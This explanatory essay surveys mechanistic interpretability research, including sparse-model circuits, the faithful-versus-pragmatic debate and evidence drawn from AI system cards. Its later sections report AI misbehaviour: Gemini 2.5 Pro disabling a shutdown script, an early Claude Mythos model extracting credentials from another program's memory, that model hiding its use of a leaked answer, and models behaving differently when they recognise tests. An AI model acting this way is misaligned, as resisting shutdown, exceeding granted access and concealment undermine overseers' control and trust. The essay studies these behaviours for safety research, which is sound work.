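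Both earlier teams had made correct observations. Wu and colleagues proved that if a neuron's input weights come from a single set of matrices and are constant on cosets, the weights must have the form that the new account describes. The account also explains why networks in the first study learned one set of four-by-four matrices much more often than another. The more common set needs as few as 25 neurons, and the other needs at least 100.

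To test the account, a program builds an ideal network from the explanation and finds its margin with a single run. It then calculates an upper bound on how far the real network's logits could be from the ideal ones. For each pair of inputs where the margin exceeds this bound, the real network must be right. Wu and colleagues applied this test to 100 networks and wrote a similar program for the coset account.

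| Basis of the proof | Average guaranteed accuracy | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 100% | 2.20 seconds |
| Coset account | 0% | not reported |
| Unified account, all networks | 50.4% | 0.75 seconds |
| Unified account, the 55% of networks with no known departure from it | 91.7% | not reported |

The guarantee averaged 50.4 percent, but it was close to 100 percent for about half the networks and 0 for most of the rest. The researchers inspected the failures and found that many lacked some of the pairs of arrows or didn't use the same vector a throughout. They concluded that they didn't understand these networks, although all 100 had the properties that the earlier papers had reported.

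The 91.7 percent figure partly reflects hindsight, because the researchers worked out which networks to exclude after seeing where the proof failed. But the reasons for exclusion are visible in the weights, so others can apply them to new networks in advance. The 0 percent figure for the coset account is also weaker evidence against it than it appears, because Wu and colleagues wrote that proof themselves and acknowledge that they may have made it more pessimistic than necessary. They consider a tight bound strong evidence for an explanation, but a poor one only weak evidence against it.

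Most of the earlier evidence showed that certain patterns exist in the weights and that the network depends on them, which is true on all three accounts. The accounts differ on how the neurons combine those patterns, and few of the experiments tested that. The evidence had still seemed sufficient because there was a lot of it and it all agreed. This happened even though the network was small enough to run on every input and mathematicians completely understand the problem it was solving.

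### Training networks to be easier to explain

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (November 2025), OpenAI researchers trained models designed to be easier to check. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand is nonzero, so each neuron has few connections. The researchers trained the models on Python code and wrote 20 tasks, each a choice between two ways to continue a program. In one task, the model must choose whether to close a string with a single or a double quotation mark.

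For each task, they searched for the smallest set of components that kept the loss at 0.15, equivalent to giving the right answer a probability of about 86 percent every time. They replaced the activation of every other component with its average. At any loss, these circuits had about 16 times fewer connections than circuits from an ordinary model equally good at predicting code.

The quotation mark circuit has 12 parts and 9 connections. One early neuron detects quotation marks of either kind, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. A later attention head uses the first neuron's signal to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's signal, which determines the closing mark. The four main components have 41 connections to the rest of the network, including some that this task doesn't use.

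The researchers chose three circuits because they looked simple, and spent about a day interpreting each by hand. They say they are "confident" about the quotation mark circuit and "reasonably confident" about one that counts nested brackets. For the third, which tracks a variable's type, they say only what they "believe" it does.

### A failure the circuit predicted

The bracket circuit produced the best test. A list inside another list has to end with two closing brackets, so the model must track how deeply the list is nested. According to the explanation, an attention head averages a signal for opening brackets over all the text so far, and a later head checks whether the average is high enough. This method should fail on long lists because the average falls as the text gets longer. In a made-up example, two opening brackets average 0.2 over 10 tokens but only 0.05 over 40 tokens, which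 is less than the 0.1 from a single bracket in 10 tokens.

The full model did fail in this way, and it also failed when the researchers put an unmatched bracket in a comment before a list. Both predictions concerned inputs that the circuit search hadn't used, and someone who knew only the task would have had little reason to make them. Long lists also caused errors in ordinary models of similar ability. Those models may use the same average, but long lists could cause errors with other methods of counting too, so this result is weaker evidence about their mechanism.

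The explanation of the bracket circuit is incomplete. The circuit's six main channels have 283 connections to the rest of the network, and the researchers left out other components with 1,217 more. They also note that many parts of the more complex circuits still do several jobs. The circuits fall short of full causal scrubbing, but the researchers avoided an easier test that patches activations between two nearly identical prompts. That test gave better scores but missed any step that was the same in both prompts, such as copying a variable's name.

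Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times more computation than ordinary ones of the same ability, so nobody is likely to build a leading model this way. OpenAI therefore also trained a sparse model alongside an ordinary one, with "bridges" that translate activations between them. When the researchers changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated that change into the ordinary model, the ordinary model became much more likely to choose the other mark. A similar experiment with colons had a weaker effect, and the researchers call these results preliminary.

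Sheng and Fu followed OpenAI's method to train sparse models on logical proofs, but they set only 25 to 90 percent of the weights to zero. For the same model and task, they extracted three circuits: a compact one made of attention outputs and MLP neurons, a wider one that also includes the parts that read and route information, and one with the parts needed to keep the loss within a fixed limit. Researchers could reasonably call any of these "the circuit", so even in a sparse model they have to say which one they are explaining.

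## How faithful an explanation needs to be

None of the explanations of language models described so far passes every test. The IOI circuit reproduces few of the model's errors, and even the circuits in sparse models fall short of full causal scrubbing. Some researchers want to keep working towards faithful explanations, while others accept partial ones or judge methods only by their practical results.

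### The argument for 99 percent

Shlegeris no longer thinks faithful explanations of realistic models are feasible. He wants researchers who work with model internals to judge their methods by how well they perform on useful tasks. One of his examples is detecting measurement tampering, in which an AI system fakes the readings that people use to check its work. Researchers can measure how often a detector catches tampering without explaining how the detector works.

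Shlegeris and Ryan Greenblatt debated the value of the field with Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind in *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?*. The sceptics argued that an explanation can score 90 percent and still leave out everything that matters, because a much weaker model also gets most of the basics right. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the loss is 7.0 for a program that uses only word frequencies, 2.1 for GPT-3.5 and 2.0 for GPT-4. An explanation of GPT-4 that recovers 98 percent of the difference between 7.0 and 2.0 has a loss of 2.1, the same as GPT-3.5, and might leave out the abilities that only GPT-4 has. The sceptics' own rough estimate was also 98 percent, and one of them concluded that explanations of large models need to reach about 99 percent.

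Existing explanations were far below that. The participants estimated that replacing the real heads with a program that follows the textbook account of induction would recover 10 to 20 percent of the loss. Nanda's best example was an explanation of the copy suppression head, which scored about 77 percent. The score fell to between 30 and 40 percent when the explanation was more specific about how the head decides where to attend.

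Nanda replied that GPT-4 gets a few crucial cases right that GPT-3.5 gets wrong, rather than being slightly better at every word, so an explanation of those cases could be valuable even with a low overall score. This is a good reply when researchers know which cases they care about, but it doesn't help them rule out a dangerous behaviour they have never seen. Nanda accepted that listing all of a model's features to show that none is deceptive would require a score of something like 99.9 percent. *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* also rejects its author's earlier view that interpretability is a realistic route to highly reliable safeguards.

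The necessary score therefore depends on the claim. A partial explanation can support the claim that a mechanism contributes to a behaviour, but the claim that nothing else contributes needs a nearly complete one. One of the sceptics also proposed a test that avoids average scores. Researchers would choose a task at which a large model is far better than a small one, and add their explanation of the large model to the small one. If this closed 80 percent of the performance gap, the explanation would have captured much of what made the large model better.

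### Pragmatic interpretability

In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) announced that the DeepMind team had moved away from trying to reverse-engineer whole networks. The team now chooses a goal that matters for safety and a measurable "proxy task" that should show progress towards that goal. The team tries the simplest methods first, including ones that don't look inside the model.

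For example, the team investigated why Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down, even after a request to allow the shutdown. They could investigate this without a circuit, by reading the model's written reasoning and changing the prompt. The reasoning suggested that the model was confused about whether to finish its maths problems or let itself be shut down. When the researchers stated in the prompt that shutdown took priority, the model always complied.

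The change came partly from the team's experience with sparse autoencoders. The team spent much of 2024 on them, measuring progress by how accurately they could rebuild activations from a few features, but it couldn't tell what a given level of error meant. It learned more by testing the prediction that classifiers built on a few of these features would cope better with unfamiliar data, which they mostly didn't. The team still considers sparse autoencoders useful for finding things nobody thought to look for.

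A proxy task can also test understanding. Nanda's proxy tasks include predictions that follow from an explanation and could turn out to be false, so a pragmatic researcher could use most of the tests for circuits. But the advice for exploratory projects is less strict and lets researchers choose the task after they have the insight. A researcher who tries several tasks and reports the one that worked has much the same problem as one who writes the explanation last. Testing the insight on another task, chosen in advance, would reduce this problem.

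### When a tool works for another reason

Shlegeris and Nanda both rely on practical results, but a tool can work for reasons other than the one its makers give. Nanda's main example of success comes from Anthropic's tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The rate of misaligned behaviour on existing tests had dropped to 0 percent, apparently because the model had become better at recognising tests. When researchers subtracted a direction associated with this recognition from the model's activations, the rate rose to about 8 percent.

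The result was useful because it gave Anthropic a reason not to trust the 0 percent rate. The usual explanation is that the model stopped treating the situation as a test and behaved more as it would in real use. But the rate could also have risen because subtracting the direction removed some of the model's general caution, or made the model worse at following its principles. If the usual explanation is right, 8 percent may be a fair estimate of how the model behaves when it doesn't treat the situation as a test, but if one of the others is right, that figure could be much too high. Researchers could compare these explanations by subtracting unrelated directions of the same size, and by checking whether subtracting the original direction also changes behaviour in conversations that show no sign of being tests.

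yogesh, in *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, a 2026 blog post, worries that once researchers judge their work by a practical measure, they stop asking separately whether they have learned anything about the model. yogesh thinks researchers should commit to one aim or the other. That seems too strict, because some results serve both. OpenAI's explanation of the bracket circuit predicted that the model would fail on long lists, which is useful to know and would have been surprising if the explanation were false. A practical success supports an explanation only if the tool would probably have failed without it being true.

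This is less of a problem for Shlegeris, who doesn't need the explanation to be right. But someone who doesn't know why a tool works will find it harder to tell when it will stop working.

### The ambitious aim

In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, Leo Gao of OpenAI defends the goal of fully understanding neural networks. Gao compares shallow methods to fixing software by changing settings until it runs. The fix may work, but nobody knows what will break it. Future AI systems will probably look very different from current ones, so Gao wants knowledge that will carry over to them. Gao also expects a detailed understanding to help when several hypotheses predict the same outward behaviour, as when a model may be hiding its aims.

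By Gao's standard, a circuit should be both necessary and sufficient for a behaviour, as tested by causal scrubbing or something better. Gao acknowledges that every existing method scores exactly zero on the strongest tests researchers can devise, so researchers have to use weaker tests for now. Gao thinks this leaves plenty of room for measurable progress, as long as the field gives more credit for rigour.

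The main evidence of progress comes from sparse models. Each of the 26 heads in the IOI circuit has 64 channels, whereas *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* explains behaviours of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons. Gao notes that the comparison is imperfect because the newer circuits come from models trained to be simple. The next goal is a fully understood model at the level of GPT-1. Researchers might learn from it how to build an understandable GPT-2.

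There is little direct evidence yet that such knowledge carries over. The closest example is the failure on long lists, which also occurred in ordinary models, though possibly for other reasons.

A commenter on Gao's post replied that no one can fully understand a model because it contains more detail than a person can hold in mind. A complete answer to even one question would have to rule out hidden structure elsewhere in the model that could change it. Researchers could settle for an informal argument, but self-repair and attention heads that lower the right answer's score make even that difficult. The commenter asked how the ambitious aim would then differ from the pragmatic one, but still wanted most of the ambitious research to continue.

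The two sides are closer on what the field should do than the titles of their posts suggest. Gao presents the post as a personal opinion, not the view of OpenAI's team. Nanda writes that ambitious work should continue, but that the next researcher to choose a project should probably pick a pragmatic one. A commenter on Nanda's post objected that Newton and Darwin could not have predicted how their discoveries would be used. The DeepMind team grants that undirected research may produce the largest breakthroughs, but thinks researchers already do too much of it because they enjoy it.

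### The objection to starting from the parts

In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott say they think the ambitious approach starts in the wrong place. They compare a large AI model to the weather, which meteorologists predict without tracing every molecule. They also argue that a good explanation has to be short enough for a person to grasp, while a leading model's weights take up terabytes. A kilobyte, or about a paragraph, is a billion times smaller than a terabyte. If a paragraph could describe what the model does, a far smaller model should have been able to do the same job.

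This argument is strong against explaining a whole model in a paragraph, but weaker against explaining one behaviour, which may depend on only a small part of the model. The quotation mark circuit, for example, has 12 parts.

Their point about rare cases is harder to answer. A short explanation leaves out exceptions, and the exceptions are often the dangerous cases. For example, the IOI circuit misses most of the model's errors. But the explanation of the bracket circuit predicted an unusual failure, so exceptions don't always get lost.

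Hendrycks and Hiscott also say that over a decade of research has produced almost no returns. Their examples include saliency maps, the BERT illusion and a 2023 DeepMind study of Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters. That study took months to find components involved in one task, and they worked less well when the format of the task changed slightly. *Assessing Skeptical Views of Interpretability Research* disputes this record and gives examples of improvements that came from interpretability. For instance, it says the discovery of induction heads led to better state space models, an alternative to transformers. This answers the charge that the research is useless, but it doesn't make the textbook account of induction heads more faithful, since a rough account can still inspire a good design.

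Hendrycks and Hiscott prefer representation engineering, which looks for patterns across many neurons that correspond to traits such as honesty, then strengthens or weakens those patterns. Williams and colleagues reply that researchers can study mechanisms without starting from the smallest parts. Biologists find mechanisms in cells, organs and whole organisms, and none of these levels is more real than the others. Explanations that start from larger patterns can also be false. Strengthening a pattern can make a model more honest even if the model doesn't normally use that pattern, as the experiments on dormant pathways showed.

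### Whether there is an explanation to find

All these positions assume that an explanation can be more or less faithful to a network. Ayonrinde and Jaburi defend this assumption by arguing that networks contain implicit explanations that researchers can extract and understand, and that an explanation's fit to a model is therefore well defined. They require mechanistic explanations to be causal and falsifiable, so a story that fits every possible result would not qualify. In their view, the field's success depends on a further conjecture, which they call the Principle of Explanatory Optimism.

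Several explanations can meet a well-defined standard equally well, as when thousands passed the same tests on the XOR network. Williams and colleagues also doubt that a network has one true division into parts. They would judge a division by how well it supports understanding, prediction and intervention, so the best choice may depend on what researchers want to do.

The two views can be reconciled. Researchers can choose to describe GPT-2 small in terms of heads, neurons or features. Once they choose heads, whether head 9.9 copies the name it attends to depends on the network, not on their aims. People with different aims may still need different degrees of accuracy.

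### What a model knew

The standard matters most when a developer uses internal evidence to say what a model knew or intended. Anthropic does this in its system cards, which report on the abilities and risks of new models. In June 2026 Anthropic wrote that Claude Mythos 5 sometimes takes reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goals. It added that its interpretability analyses indicate the model "is aware that these actions are transgressive".

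Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026) gives detailed evidence for similar claims about an earlier model. In one case, a user asked an early version to submit a signed code change, but the model lacked the necessary credentials. It searched the computer's files for them, then tried to extract them from another program's memory. A sparse autoencoder feature for "unsafe and risky code" was intermittently active, and an NLA-style description called the attempt "risky". Anthropic concluded that the model showed some awareness that its actions might be unsafe or cross a boundary, but that neither tool gave clear evidence that it knew they were explicitly wrong.

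The feature might have been active because the model was writing risky code. Researchers could test this by having the user explicitly permit the same search. If the feature were just as active, it would be responding to the type of code rather than to whether the model was breaking a rule.

Anthropic also varied the feature's strength. Weakening it made the model do the task by ordinary means. Strengthening it made the search less common, not more, because the model refused more often. In some other cases, a moderate increase encouraged the bad action and a larger one suppressed it. Anthropic attributes this to the feature representing both the action and its bad connotations, which lead to refusal when strong enough.

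This account would fit an increase in bad behaviour, a decrease, or a switch from one to the other, so the direction of the effect is weak evidence for it. The refusals are better evidence, since they suggest that a strong enough signal makes the model treat the task as unsafe. But they don't show that the model judged the search to be wrong when the signal was at its normal strength and the model went ahead. Anthropic also notes that the ten emotion directions most similar to the feature were all for negative emotions. But the three closest had a similarity of only 0.13, on a scale where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated. It would help to know how often the ten emotion directions closest to other features are also all negative.

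In another case, the model's behavior and written reasoning are evidence of concealment even without the features. An early version of the model accidentally saw the answer to its task in the results of a database search and used it without saying so. It wrote in its reasoning that its margin of error should look "tight but not implausibly tight". Features linked to cheating activated only after the answer appeared, which fits Anthropic's conclusion that the original search was an accident.

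### Whether a model knew it was being tested

Anthropic also used NLA-style descriptions to look for signs that Mythos Preview recognised tests. In automated audits, where another AI system acts out invented scenarios, 7.6 percent of the model's turns showed such signs. In most of these turns, the model didn't mention a test in its output. Anthropic found signs in only seven of about 2,700 turns from real coding sessions.

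This baseline is helpful, but the audits also covered more dramatic subjects. In one, a user of an illegal online market tried to buy enriched uranium. The descriptions might mention a "safety evaluation" because such requests are typical of tests, even if the model hadn't classified this one as a test. Anthropic acknowledges that false signs of test awareness could be more common in high-stakes real conversations. The results of a second method, a probe trained to recognise test-like prompts, agreed only weakly with the descriptions. A better comparison would use real and invented conversations on equally serious subjects.

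Whether this recognition affects behaviour is a separate question. When Anthropic suppressed related directions in an earlier version of the model, cooperation with misuse and harmful instructions increased modestly, but there were limited effects on deception, power-seeking and self-preservation. Suppressing directions tests a causal claim much more directly than a description does.

The claim about Claude Mythos 5.2 is more ambitious. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that Anthropic gave 43 percent of the model's audit transcripts a high score for test awareness, compared with 36 percent for Opus 5.5. An AI investigator examined each transcript with interpretability tools, and a judge scored it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more meant that the model internally treated the situation as a test and let this shape a substantive choice.

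cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no indication of how the model's behaviour changed, or by how much. The score is also a causal claim based on a reading of the model's internal state, which Karvonen and colleagues advise treating as only suggestive. Researchers could test it by returning to the point just before each choice, suppressing the signs of test awareness and letting the model continue many times. If the choice changed more often than when they suppressed unrelated directions of the same size, that would be good evidence that test awareness had influenced it.
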